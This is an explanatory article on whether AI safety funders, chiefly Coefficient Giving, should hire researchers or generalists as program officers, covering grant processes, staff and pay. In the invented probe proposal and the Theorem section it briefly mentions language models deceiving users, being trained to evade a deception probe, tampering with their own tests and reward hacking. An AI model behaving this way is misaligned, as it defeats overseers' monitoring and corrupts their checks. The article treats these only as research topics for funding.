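# Technical researchers versus generalists as program officers for AI safety funders

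## What program officers at AI safety funders do

A program officer, or grantmaker, finds projects for a funder to support, investigates them and recommends how much to give. At AI safety funders, the projects are meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or loss of control. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen sort the work their organisation funds into visibility (such as tests of what new models can do), safeguards (technical methods and policy proposals) and capacity (fellowships, career programmes and conferences). People in the field disagree about whether program officers should have been researchers themselves, especially those who choose among technical projects.

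Coefficient Giving, Berger and Oehlsen's organisation, is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its technical team made $40 million in grants in 2024, according to the job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), and more than $150 million in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship page from the training programme MATS. A second Coefficient Giving advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), puts the governance team's 2025 total at over $140 million and projects about $1 billion in 2026 for AI and biosecurity together. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) gives roughly the same figure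 for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, so the AI total is uncertain. Other funders are much smaller. The Alignment Project, a programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth a little over $5 million from an industry-linked fund. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses, has the widest list of private funders. It reports that Longview Philanthropy directed $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026, that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025, and that the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 but will give an estimated $250 million in 2026.

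### From a call for proposals to a renewal

Many grants begin with a request for proposals, a public document that describes the work a funder wants and invites applications. Writing one is a research job. According to MATS, drafting a single section usually takes a long literature review and the opinions of many outsiders. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical research, issued in 2025 with about $40 million to spend, described 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites and three as facing a high bar, and they conceded that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". What officers know therefore affects what researchers propose.

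Applicants to that call first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. If staff were interested, the applicant submitted research plans, a timeline and a budget, and staff aimed to decide within about two months. Staff would often decide on a small grant after a short video call, while larger grants took more discussion. They expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance also began with an expression of interest, and it listed the criteria for the first reading: a plausible theory of change (an argument for how the project would lower the risk), a track record, and strategic judgment. The budget and the project's own risks could be left until the full application.

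In a popular call, most applications fail at the first reading. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round of the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 (about one in eight) and funded 60 of those. Staff chose the shortlist based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the proposals.

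Coefficient Giving puts more weight on the individual officer. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, the officer talks to a possible grantee, writes a short note so that senior colleagues can decide whether to continue (some teams skip this), and then investigates for one to three months, or four to six for complex or multi-year grants. The grantee spends around 20 hours on a typical investigation, answering questions about the work, the obstacles and what different sums would buy. Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) profiles a governance officer who tries to ask early what piece of evidence would be most likely to change his mind, and then goes to get it. If a proposal looks weak but is in an area he doesn't know, he might call an expert for fifteen minutes. If the project lead seems overstretched, he talks to the lead.

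The officer then writes up the case for a grant of a specific size and debates it with managers and senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two. The grant still needs legal checks and a formal decision by an outside partner, but Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of the grants its leaders conditionally approved were funded, and that most of the exceptions came from grantees who asked to cancel or postpone. Some senior officers can also recommend grants from a small pool without the usual approval. Approvers rely on the officer's judgment. Coefficient Giving says in its technical advertisement that it expects "to rely significantly on grantmakers' inside views", meaning their own understanding of the research, sometimes for an entire research agenda.

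After the funder pays out a grant, the officer commonly checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. When the grant nears its end and is eligible for renewal, the officer investigates again, looking mainly at what the grantee has done with the first grant.

Projects often change between the application and the program officer's recommendation. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025), an officer on Coefficient Giving's technical team, describes a researcher who asked him for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged larger plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant to start a venture in formal software verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification). The founders set up a company, Theorem, which entered the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in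 its cohort. According to Mendel, they said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. This is decent evidence that an officer can change what a grantee attempts, but much weaker evidence that the grant reduced AI risk, since a valuation measures what investors hope to earn.

### Active grantmaking

Program officers do passive grantmaking when they choose among applications, and active grantmaking when they decide what project should exist, find someone to lead it and fund it. Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's governance team, says his team first looks for a critical gap, then headhunts a founder, then helps the new project start quickly. The dozens of projects he would like to see include a credible scorecard of AI companies and additional specialised auditors. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than applications or renewals do, and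 his team closed its call for governance applications to free up time for it.

Active grantmaking on a smaller scale can be quite informal. Coefficient Giving describes a biosecurity officer who asked a contact whether anyone interesting had attended a recent event. The contact named a master's graduate in Europe. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, the officer recommended several months of support so that the graduate could leave a job and move into the field. An AI security officer was more systematic, listing the lines of security research that seemed most necessary, estimating how many people worked on each, and then trying to fill the worst gaps.

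The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, uses temporary evaluators, who have at times included the writer Scott Alexander. In a reply to Muehlhauser, he said these evaluators investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars based on common-sense reasons, such as an organisation seeming good and needing money. Muehlhauser answered that, as far as he knew, nearly all of that fund's grants respond to applications, and that active grantmaking usually takes much more time and context. These are rather different jobs, and a person might suit only one of them.

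*What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) objects to both passive and active grantmaking because they combine two judgments: whether a project is worth doing and whether a particular person should do it. Passive grantmaking requires an applicant with both a good idea and the ability to carry it out, while active grantmaking requires an officer who happens to know the right person. The post recommends making the two judgments separately, and cites an open call by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that welcomes ideas from people who don't expect to run the project.

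### Four kinds of knowledge

Arguments about whom to hire for this work often turn on words like "technical" and "context", which cover at least four different things.

Research experience here means having carried out and published technical research on AI safety or machine learning. Technical literacy is the ability to judge whether a proposal is feasible and new, and to discuss it with researchers in technical terms. Coefficient Giving lists the two separately in its technical job advertisement and says published safety research is useful but "not a hard requirement". Knowledge of the field's people and institutions means knowing who does good work, who might be free to lead something, and what a company or ministry would adopt. General judgment is the ability to identify the consideration that matters, assess a person or organisation, and know when to stop checking.

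People can have research experience without the other things the job needs. The biosecurity officer above spent years in a wet laboratory working on evolutionary biology, then had to go to meetings and conferences to get to know people in biosecurity. Mendel writes that strong researchers sometimes apply to his team but have qualities that disqualify them, because the job needs skills that matter less in research. Technical knowledge is also specific to particular research areas. A fellow grantmaker commented under Mendel's post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less impactful grants in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and in theory, because the commenter did not know those areas nearly as well.

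Literacy without a research career is common. The AI security officer studied computer science and statistics, worked as a product manager, and has since learned about hardware architecture and formal verification on the job. The governance officer with the fifteen-minute calls, whose strength is in people and institutions, took a degree in social studies, worked on housing policy and spent about a year on AI safety outreach at universities. He says the only thing his degree lacked for the job was some computer science. An experienced hospital administrator who has never read a machine learning paper would be an example of general judgment on its own. Real cases are harder to find among grantmakers, though MATS lists a former management consultant and a former employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell in supporting posts on the technical team. None of these people has only one of the four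 today, and a funder probably wouldn't have hired them if they did.

### An invented proposal

In an invented example, two researchers a year out of their doctorates ask for $400,000 over eighteen months to build a probe that would detect when a language model is deceiving its user. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They budget $250,000 for salaries, $90,000 for computing, $20,000 for travel and $40,000 for their university's overheads. The guide to research areas that Coefficient Giving published with its 2025 call shows what an officer would want to know about the science. The governance call and the process described above suggest most of the officer's other questions.

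1. Can the method work? A probe can pick up a pattern in the data that the model itself never learned to represent. The guide suggests training the same probe on random labels, or on activations from a randomised model, and comparing its accuracy. A technically literate officer can check that the plan includes such a control. Seeing that the control would mislead in this particular set-up probably takes someone with research experience.
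2. Is it new? The guide already cites probes for falsehoods, for jailbroken answers and for code that tampers with its own tests. Literacy is enough for the published work. Finding out that another group is about to publish the same thing takes knowledge of people.
3. Would it beat a simpler method? With plenty of labelled examples the researchers could fine-tune the model itself as a classifier, and with few they could just prompt one. The guide insists on such comparisons, though it adds that a weaker probe may still help in combination. This is a matter of technical literacy.
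4. If it worked, would the risk fall? The guide's writers knew of no probe that had yet proved useful for realistic oversight. The officer has to picture which company would run this one and what its staff would do when it raised an alarm. That calls for general judgment and knowledge of institutions, with enough literacy to keep the picture realistic.
5. Could it do harm? A developer might train a model against the probe until the model deceived without setting it off. Literacy helps the officer see the danger, and judgment is what weighs it.
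6. Can this team deliver? The officer rings referees and asks who did the hard part of the earlier papers. This is mostly knowledge of people, plus judgment, although someone with research experience may read the papers themselves more shrewdly.
7. Is the budget right? Some of this is arithmetic. Overheads of $40,000 on direct costs of $360,000 come to 11%, and the 2025 call capped them at 10%, so the applicants would have to cut $4,000. Whether $90,000 is a sensible sum for computing is a question for someone technically literate.
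8. Would it happen without the grant? An AI company may be about to hire both applicants, or another funder may be about to pay. An officer learns this from people.

The officer would also ask whether changing the project would improve it. An officer with research experience might want to add a stage in which a separate team looks for deceptions the probe misses. One who knew the field well might introduce a third collaborator. An officer with neither advantage could still propose funding the first six months and making the rest of the grant depend on the results.

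Two people could agree with everything on that list and still hire differently, because they disagree about how often a grant decision depends on the first question and how often on the sixth. The dispute is over which of the four kinds of knowledge a funder must have on its own staff, and which it can get from outside when a grant calls for it. Every officer could have the knowledge, or one colleague could have it and advise the others. Outside help could be a phone call, a written review or a panel. Such help is easy to get on a finished proposal, but harder when an officer is still working out what organisation ought to exist, because the officer has to decide whom to ask, and about what, without a proposal to send.

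## Whom the funders have hired

The people who have chosen or overseen technical grants at Coefficient Giving include a former OpenAI engineer, a forecaster, two interpretability researchers and two economists. Until 2026 there were only a few of them at a time, so each arrival or departure greatly changed what the team knew.

### The technical team before 2025

Daniel Dewey was the first to lead the programme. Catherine Olsson joined him in January 2019, after working as a research engineer at OpenAI and Google Brain. According to *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019), she had a master's degree in computer science from MIT and a degree in neuroscience. She spent part of her first months interviewing applicants for the funder's fellowship for doctoral students in AI. By 2020 or 2021, Nick Beckstead was managing both of them, along with Asya Bergal, who worked half-time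 on the team.

Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021, and for a while nobody was in charge of technical grants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, handled the larger ones, including those to the research laboratory Redwood Research. Bergal handled the smaller ones, which came from the doctoral fellowship and a call for proposals that Beckstead had started. Then Karnofsky moved to direct work, and Bergal began working full-time on the capacity-building team.

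In *AMA* (2023), a public Q&A in which staff discussed the funder's hiring, Muehlhauser gave a reason for the gap. He wrote that Dewey and Olsson had left for more direct work, and that since then it had been "hard to find technical folks who want to focus on grantmaking". Researchers hired by a funder can usually go back to research.

Ajeya Cotra took over in the autumn of 2022. She had joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016, with a degree in electrical engineering and computer science from Berkeley. Her early projects, according to Open Philanthropy's staff page *Ajeya Cotra*, included the returns on funding different catastrophic risks, the social value of an extra home in a city like San Francisco, and whether cage-free systems are better for hens. In AI, she had written the "Bio Anchors" report, a forecast of when very powerful systems might arrive. She is hard to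 classify as either a technical researcher or a generalist, because she was technically literate and had done research for six years, but mostly on forecasting and strategy, while the team's grants went to people working on machine learning.

The FTX Future Fund, another large funder of the field, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, and Cotra spent her first months making emergency grants to organisations that had depended on the fund. Normal grantmaking resumed around the end of January 2023. She then recruited privately and hired Max Nadeau, who started in October 2023. Jake Mendel followed in November 2024.

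Both men had done interpretability research. Nadeau had worked on image classifiers and language models, and Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their staff pages, Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau* and Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel*, also list other experience. Nadeau had organised courses and residencies for people entering AI safety, and Mendel had worked on models of pandemics.

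Cotra herself moved soon afterwards to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led the technical programme in 2024, contributed to the strategy for AI giving in 2025, and now studies loss-of-control risks.

### The hiring round of 2023

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts across its teams working on global catastrophic risks. Cotra was hiring for four roles: generalist grantmaker, grantmaker specialising in one subfield (such as interpretability or alignment theory), research associate and executive assistant. Only the executive assistant role did not require much technical skill. "Generalist" here seems to have meant someone who would cover all of technical safety, rather than someone with no research experience in the field.

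The subfield post defined expertise by research area, but a team of only two grantmakers can't have a specialist for every area it funds.

In *AMA*, one participant questioned Open Philanthropy's pay, estimating that technical safety researchers at non-profits earned roughly $100,000 to $400,000, with the upper end well above what it was offering. Open Philanthropy replied that it aimed for the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations, but accepted that research jobs were a realistic alternative for the people it wanted on the technical team. It had already raised the advertised pay for some technical posts moderately and planned a separate pay scale for them.

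The funder's recruiters also said that they weigh anonymised work tests heavily, and that only a minority of hires applied through referrals or active networking. Work tests should help candidates with good judgment and an unusual CV. Still, the AI teams had made several of their latest hires, including Nadeau, outside public rounds. A private round can include a work test too, but only people the funder already knows of, or hears about from others, can take it.

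### Who is on the technical team now

Two economists direct the team. Peter Favaloro, who leads the programme, previously oversaw the funder's work on how to divide money among catastrophic risks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Peter Favaloro*, he has a master's degree from the London School of Economics, did research on the economics of public goods, and worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, partly in its Systemized Intelligence Lab. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, the other program director, has a doctorate in economics and held posts at Oxford. According to Coefficient Giving's *Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan*, he joined the funder in 2022 as lead researcher on the team that compares causes, focusing on global health, and moved to AI more recently. Neither appears to have had research experience in AI before joining the AI team, unless Favaloro's time in the Bridgewater lab counts.

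Most of the grantmakers who work under them do have research experience. Nadeau is still there. Matt MacDermott, who has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London, joined in January 2026 from LawZero, where he was a research scientist (Coefficient Giving, *Matt MacDermott*). Aidan Ewart joined the same month, having been an undergraduate at Bristol and, around the same time, an Anthropic Fellow (Coefficient Giving, *Aidan Ewart*). Research experience can therefore vary widely even within one small team.

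By contrast, Erin Robertson, who joined in May 2026, founded and co-directed Arcadia Impact, a charity that builds up the AI safety field. Over three and a half years, she oversaw its growth from two employees to more than 20. According to Coefficient Giving's *Erin Robertson*, she also ran Arcadia's LASR Labs programme, helped to start an alignment team there, and studied mathematics and philosophy. She learned much of what she knows about researchers and new organisations by managing them.

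Mendel's current position is less clear. MATS lists him as a program officer on the technical team, but Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* lists him as a senior program officer in Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. He has probably changed teams and kept some technical work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* names him and MacDermott as the two officers who recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

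It is hard to tell which of these people Coefficient Giving hired through its November 2025 round. It closed applications for technical grantmakers on 24 November, planned a paid work test of six to eight hours over the following weeks, and hoped to make offers in February. MacDermott and Ewart started in January, so they were probably hired separately. Robertson started in May, which fits the timetable better. If she was hired through the round, the funder advertised for technical grantmakers and chose someone whose main achievement was building an organisation. But only the dates link her to the round, and the funder may have made other hires.

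Research experience also means different things to different critics, and a list of former interpretability researchers would not reassure all of them. A commenter on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* argued that most of the funder's grantmakers lack strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment, though the commenter thought some, including Mendel, understood a fair amount.

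### What the technical team required

In its technical advert of November 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for technical literacy but not publications, though it thought research experience especially useful in senior posts. It measured seniority in years of relevant experience, and counted any activity in which the candidate spent a significant part of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, including a mentorship programme or a job at an organisation that does such work.

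A senior program associate, the lowest of the three ranks, would typically have six months to two years of experience in technical AI safety. An associate program officer could have two to four years in the field, or at least six months in it and at least three years in another profession. A senior program officer could have five years in the field, or two years in it and six elsewhere. Someone with no publications who had managed engineering projects for six years and then worked on AI safety for two could therefore apply to oversee a large share of the budget.

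The funder would pay such a person less than a researcher, however. Two adverts from the end of 2025 give a rough estimate of the difference. A senior program officer on the technical team could expect between about $211,600 and $286,700, depending on location and technical background. Coefficient Giving's advert for a governance post at the same rank gave a range of about $229,400 to the same maximum. Those figures were all for the San Francisco Bay Area, so the range depended only on technical background. A strong background in AI research was thus worth up to about $57,000 a year, or 25%, to a senior officer in the Bay Area.

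This is presumably the separate pay scale the funder had planned in 2023, or something close to it. The premium suggests that the funder values research experience quite highly even where it doesn't require it. It may also simply reflect that researchers can earn more elsewhere. A funder that sets pay by candidates' reasonable alternatives would have to offer researchers more even if it thought they made no better grants than generalists.

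The team also looks for both general and technical strengths in junior grantmaking fellows. MATS lists communication, critical thinking, judgment, initiative and pragmatism first, followed by evidence of technical knowledge, such as a co-authored paper, a relevant degree or a job at a safety organisation. Technical knowledge matters slightly less for fellows with a generalist profile. A fellow's work depends partly on how technical they are.

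Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, also from November 2025, called technical expertise "a positive, but not at all required" for the team's chief of staff. Ben Bateman took the post in May 2026. He has a degree in English literature and spent six years at GiveWell before becoming director of operations at a biosecurity organisation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Bateman*.

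The chief of staff can affect grants without making them. Possible projects in the advert included drafting the team's growth strategy, launching a new request for proposals, and working out how to recruit senior technical people. For the last, the chief of staff would meet AI researchers outside the organisation, find out what they wanted from a job and design one that might attract them. Program officers would still supply the technical content of a request for proposals, while the chief of staff would make sure that they wrote it on time and that suitable people applied.

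### The governance team and the other generalist posts

Muehlhauser has led AI governance grantmaking since about 2019. He explained in *AMA* that he hired late because the strategy kept changing and he was afraid of recruiting people into jobs that might disappear. He later considered this a mistake and wished he had started expanding the team by 2021. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do alone, and Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell then joined through non-public hiring rounds. One officer who has since left took the job straight after graduate school because it was the only AI safety job available at the time.

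In a 2026 comment, Muehlhauser wrote that generalist grantmaking posts often suit people straight out of an undergraduate degree, or during or just after graduate school, and gave as examples four of his own hires, Levin, Hazell and two others he called Nick and Catherine. Specialist and senior posts usually require several years of work experience. He was replying to Scott Alexander, who had understood from Hazell that the funder wanted people with perhaps six years' experience. Another commenter pointed out that all four hires had gone to Harvard or Oxford. These are among the most selective universities in the world, so the examples are weaker evidence that someone with an ordinary degree and little work experience would be hired.

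Coefficient Giving explicitly took the generalist approach in its spring 2026 advert for posts in governance, capacity building, biosecurity, special projects and the executive team. It told candidates that they didn't need technical expertise, such as the ability to replicate a technical paper. They did need some familiarity with catastrophic risks, as well as initiative, social awareness, critical thinking and judgment. The technical team had no posts in the round, so the advert did not relax that team's standard.

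The teams in the round looked for different backgrounds. The capacity-building team, which funds ways of bringing people into the field, told candidates that its work often suits a generalist mindset better than deep specialisation. The biosecurity team reported that many of its most effective grantmakers had no background in biology, though it made an exception for work where AI and biology meet. This comparison is useful for AI safety because biosecurity is also a technical subject, but it rests on the funder's judgment of its own staff. The special projects team wanted a relatively deep and broad understanding of AI strategy. Ben Goldhaber, who joined that team in April 2026, had set up new organisations at the Future of Life Foundation and expanded a research hub at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber*, his degree is in foreign service.

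Even the governance team was looking for specialists alongside its generalists:

- A China specialist had to speak fluent Mandarin and have a strong background in Chinese politics, policy, business, economics or recent history. The work was to support Chinese contributions to AI safety and cooperation with the West.
- An information security specialist would fund ways to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to prevent sabotage, and to let outside auditors examine models securely.
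- For grants on US policy, the team suggested three profiles. One was a technical governance specialist who could work with policymakers in Washington, another was an expert in building political coalitions, and the last was a campaign strategist.

The China post strictly required language and country knowledge, but the advert set no particular qualification for the security post. Perhaps the funder expected to recognise a good security candidate from their record. Also, nobody can learn Mandarin on the job in a few months, while the AI security officer described earlier picked up much of his technical knowledge after he started.

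Some governance jobs require about as much technical knowledge as jobs on the technical team. The advert with the Bay Area salaries, which had a priority deadline of 15 December 2025, was for an officer to fund work on AI companies' safety frameworks, the rules companies use to decide what precautions a powerful model needs. Coefficient Giving required technical fluency, which it described in much the same terms as the literacy it wanted on the technical team. A doctorate or several years of machine learning engineering would help. The officer also had to understand how AI companies make decisions internally and be credible to senior people there. Most of the officer's time would go to creating projects and looking for people to run them.

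Coefficient Giving's newest team spreads the requirements across several people. Caleb Watney joined in July 2026 to oversee US AI policy and other public policy work. He had co-founded and jointly run the Institute for Progress, which Coefficient Giving had supported from early on (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* lists three strengths that the grantmakers on his founding team should cover between them, with each person needing real depth in only one: technical fluency, the ability to start new policy organisations, and skill in building coalitions.

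Under this arrangement, a coalition-builder can ask a technically fluent colleague whether a proposed safety standard makes sense. The arrangement works best if the team is large enough to have every strength and its members know when to ask. Pay on the US policy team depended on rank, with one figure for each grantmaking level and no stated premium for technical knowledge. Pay in the spring round varied with team and location. It isn't clear whether the funder has dropped the premium or doesn't apply it to these posts.

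### Headcount and grants

The technical team's grants have grown much faster than its staff. The table gives the best available figures.

| Year | People choosing technical grants | Technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No one person in charge until Cotra began in the autumn | About $25 million |
| 2023 | Cotra, joined by Nadeau in October | About $25 million by October |
| 2024 | Cotra and Nadeau, joined by Mendel in November | $40 million |
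| 2025 | Three grantmakers by November | More than $150 million |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are Cotra's estimates. For 2025, Coefficient Giving expected more than $130 million when it advertised in November, but MATS gives a later and probably better total of more than $150 million. The MATS total works out to about $50 million for each of the three grantmakers, compared with about $20 million each in 2024, excluding Mendel's two months.

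The technical team, including support staff and managers, had tripled within a year to six people, according to Coefficient Giving. The governance team had 11 at the same time. Dividing each team's 2025 grants by its headcount gives about $25 million per person on the technical team and $13 million on the governance team. This doesn't mean that technical officers are twice as productive, because Muehlhauser's governance team was putting more of its effort into active grantmaking, which is slow, and technical projects can spend a great deal on computing.

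The earlier years give reason not to read much into such ratios. Open Philanthropy gave considerably more to technical AI safety in 2022 and 2023 than in any of the several years before, with fewer full-time staff in the area than it had between 2015 and 2021. Grants to a few large organisations can raise the total quickly even when staff have no time for small applications. Cotra believed in 2023 that with more staff the team could easily at least double its giving.

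Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building combined in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. If the technical team's grants all fall within those totals, they made up about a quarter in 2024 and over two-fifths in 2025. There is no separate technical figure for 2026 to add to the table.

Individual grants have become much bigger. In 2026 the funder approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute, founded by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. That approval came 12 days after the funder first spoke with Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the officer who investigates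 it.

These changes could make an officer's own knowledge matter more, because the officer has fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and less time to consult anyone. They could also change which knowledge matters. An officer considering a very large grant to a famous mathematician or an established laboratory has less need to check whether one experiment would work and more need to judge whether the recipient can spend the money well.

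### Other funders

Some other funders use people outside their permanent grantmaking staff to judge projects. Alexander said in his exchange with Muehlhauser that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators have been in the AI safety community for a while but may not have six years of experience in the subject. They need enough general knowledge to compare organisations quickly, and the fund doesn't have to offer them a career. Staff who shortlist proposals for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project must be able to recognise a plausible one, but they can leave much of the detailed technical assessment to the expert reviewers.

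The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects working on long-term risks, has explicitly considered temperament in choosing a chair. A participant in *AMA* who had listed reasons someone might be a poor fit for that job said grantmaking is hard because it involves turning down people one may know socially, making difficult trade-offs without much feedback, and working among people with strong incentives to manipulate the grantmaker. An Open Philanthropy employee largely agreed, and added that a person too attached to perfect, beautifully justified answers would struggle, a trait that a researcher might well have, as might a philosopher or a lawyer.

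Funders also draw on the same small group of people. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, has a profile titled *Ajeya Cotra* in its AI team pages, dating from when Cotra was a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy. The profile mentions her $25 million program on benchmarks for AI agents but doesn't state what she did for Schmidt Sciences. The governance officer who had come straight from graduate school had two and a half years of grantmaking experience when they left Coefficient Giving to work on grantmaking strategy at another funder, the Astralis Foundation.

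## The case for hiring researchers

The argument for hiring researchers starts with the work program officers do before an applicant has finished a proposal. Jake Mendel made this argument in November 2025, a year after joining Coefficient Giving's technical team, in a recruiting post titled *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. He had previously worked mostly on speculative mathematical theory. In the comments, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving added detail, and a critic argued that the funder needed a different kind of researcher.

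### Drawing out better proposals

Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals to judge. He writes calls for proposals, pitches research agendas to promising researchers, and steers applicants towards projects that are more ambitious or better aimed. As he puts it, "grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them". He thinks outsiders wrongly imagine officers sorting a pile of applications in which the excellent ones are obvious, so that a better officer would only improve the choices near the borderline.

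Research knowledge should help with all of this. To persuade a good machine learning researcher to change subject, an officer has to explain what others have tried, what is still missing and what a sensible first experiment would be, and answer unexpected questions. Steering is probably harder. Suppose an applicant wants to test a method for detecting deception on a small model. Any officer could suggest a bigger model, but it takes some feel for the research to know whether that would make the result more convincing or just more expensive. In its technical job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said that officers would go back and forth with applicants over their research ideas, and that a larger team could suggest changes to the research of its biggest grantees.

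The best example is the 2025 call for technical research. Mendel wrote the guide to its research areas with Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro, and Open Philanthropy published the guide that February, about three months after he arrived. His colleague believes that Mendel's contributions on interpretability and theory brought in better proposals than the colleague's own attempt would have. The call may also affect people who don't apply, since another commenter uses it to help people who want to move into AI safety think about what experiments they might run. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* was partly an invitation to newcomers, and noted that many researchers had switched to safety in recent years and done valuable work. Newcomers would find it hard to notice if the call described a research area badly.

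Favaloro is an economist, so not everyone who writes such a call for proposals needs to have been a researcher. The colleague's claim covers only two areas, both of which Mendel knew well. It also relies on a comparison with a hypothetical call, although the colleague did see the proposals that came in.

### The Theorem grant

Mendel's main example is the request for $10,000 of computing that grew into a $1 million grant. The applicant was Jason Gross, who founded Theorem with Rajashree Agrawal, a machine learning research engineer. Mendel liked formal software verification because it could help defenders against cyberattacks and might limit reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted.

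VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem came out of Y Combinator's spring 2025 batch, employed four people, and raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. Gross first approached Mendel in about November 2024, so the founders went from a small computing request to a start-up accelerator within months. The article doesn't mention the grant. The claim that the founders would otherwise have aimed lower is Mendel's report of what they said. They are well placed to know, but they also have reason to be generous to a funder.

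It is less clear that the grant needed a researcher as its program officer. Gross was the expert on verification. According to VentureBeat, he had earned a doctorate at MIT working on verified cryptographic code that now protects ordinary web traffic, which he estimates took fifteen person-years. Mendel's research was in interpretability. He seems to have contributed encouragement, a willingness to back a much bigger plan, and a view of how verification could matter to AI safety. Forming that view takes technical literacy and some thought about how AI systems might fail. A good generalist could have supplied the encouragement, and perhaps the other two as well. The case is good evidence for Mendel's point that officers can create projects, but weaker evidence that they should have done research.

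The wider argument has the same gap. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) also advises new grantmakers that most of the value comes from finding or creating opportunities. Someone can accept this and still prefer generalists, since Luke Muehlhauser's governance team spends much of its time creating projects and mostly hires people who haven't done technical research. Mendel's argument works only if technical projects are different because proposing a better plan requires understanding the science.

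### Areas that a funder can't assess

Mendel's colleague makes that claim most directly. The colleague says the interpretability and theory grants would have been fewer and less impactful without Mendel, and gives two reasons besides the better proposals. The first, which the colleague calls the obvious benefit, is that Mendel judges proposals in these areas more accurately. The second is that he evaluates them faster and is more comfortable defending them, so the team makes more grants and more varied ones.

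The ability to defend a grant matters because officers at Coefficient Giving have to argue for their grants internally. An officer might like a theory proposal but be unable to say why its central definition is better than three earlier ones. With limited time, the officer may drop the proposal, or never start on it, because an evaluation proposal in the same pile is easier to explain. This can happen even if nobody rejects theory.

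According to Mendel, shortages of staff time and expertise affect entire areas. When the team doesn't fund something readers wish it would, he says, there is a good chance that staff have too little time to think about it or "lack the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". His colleague suspects that the team is neglecting several more areas about as large as interpretability and theory. The colleague thinks additional officers add more value by taking ownership of new areas than by slightly improving decisions in the old ones.

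These two explanations for neglect imply different hires. If staff lack time, any capable officer would help, including one who took over renewals to give a colleague time to think. If staff can't judge the work, the funder needs someone who can. Mendel doesn't say how often each is the problem, and knowing that would settle much of the dispute.

The post and comments all come from people who were trying to recruit. Mendel ends by asking readers to apply, and his colleague says more people should join them. They wanted technical applicants, so they had a reason to make the job sound important, especially for technical people. Still, they saw first-hand how officers spend their time and which proposals the team found hard to judge. It is also a little awkward for a funder to admit that it ignores some areas because it can't evaluate them, although here the admission helped their recruiting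 pitch.

They can't show that a researcher is better than a generalist in the same post. When Mendel received his offer, recruiters told him that nobody else was still under consideration, so his colleague is comparing the team with Mendel to the team with the post vacant. A strong generalist might also have increased the number of grants, though perhaps in other areas, and nobody knows how good those grants would have been.

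Mendel's figures have a similar limitation. He reports that the team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that staff thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If they were right, spending on excellent projects roughly tripled along with spending on borderline ones. But the headcount includes managers and support staff, and the number of grantmakers rose only from two to three, so many of the new staff were not researchers choosing grants. The staff were also judging their own work when they estimated its impact.

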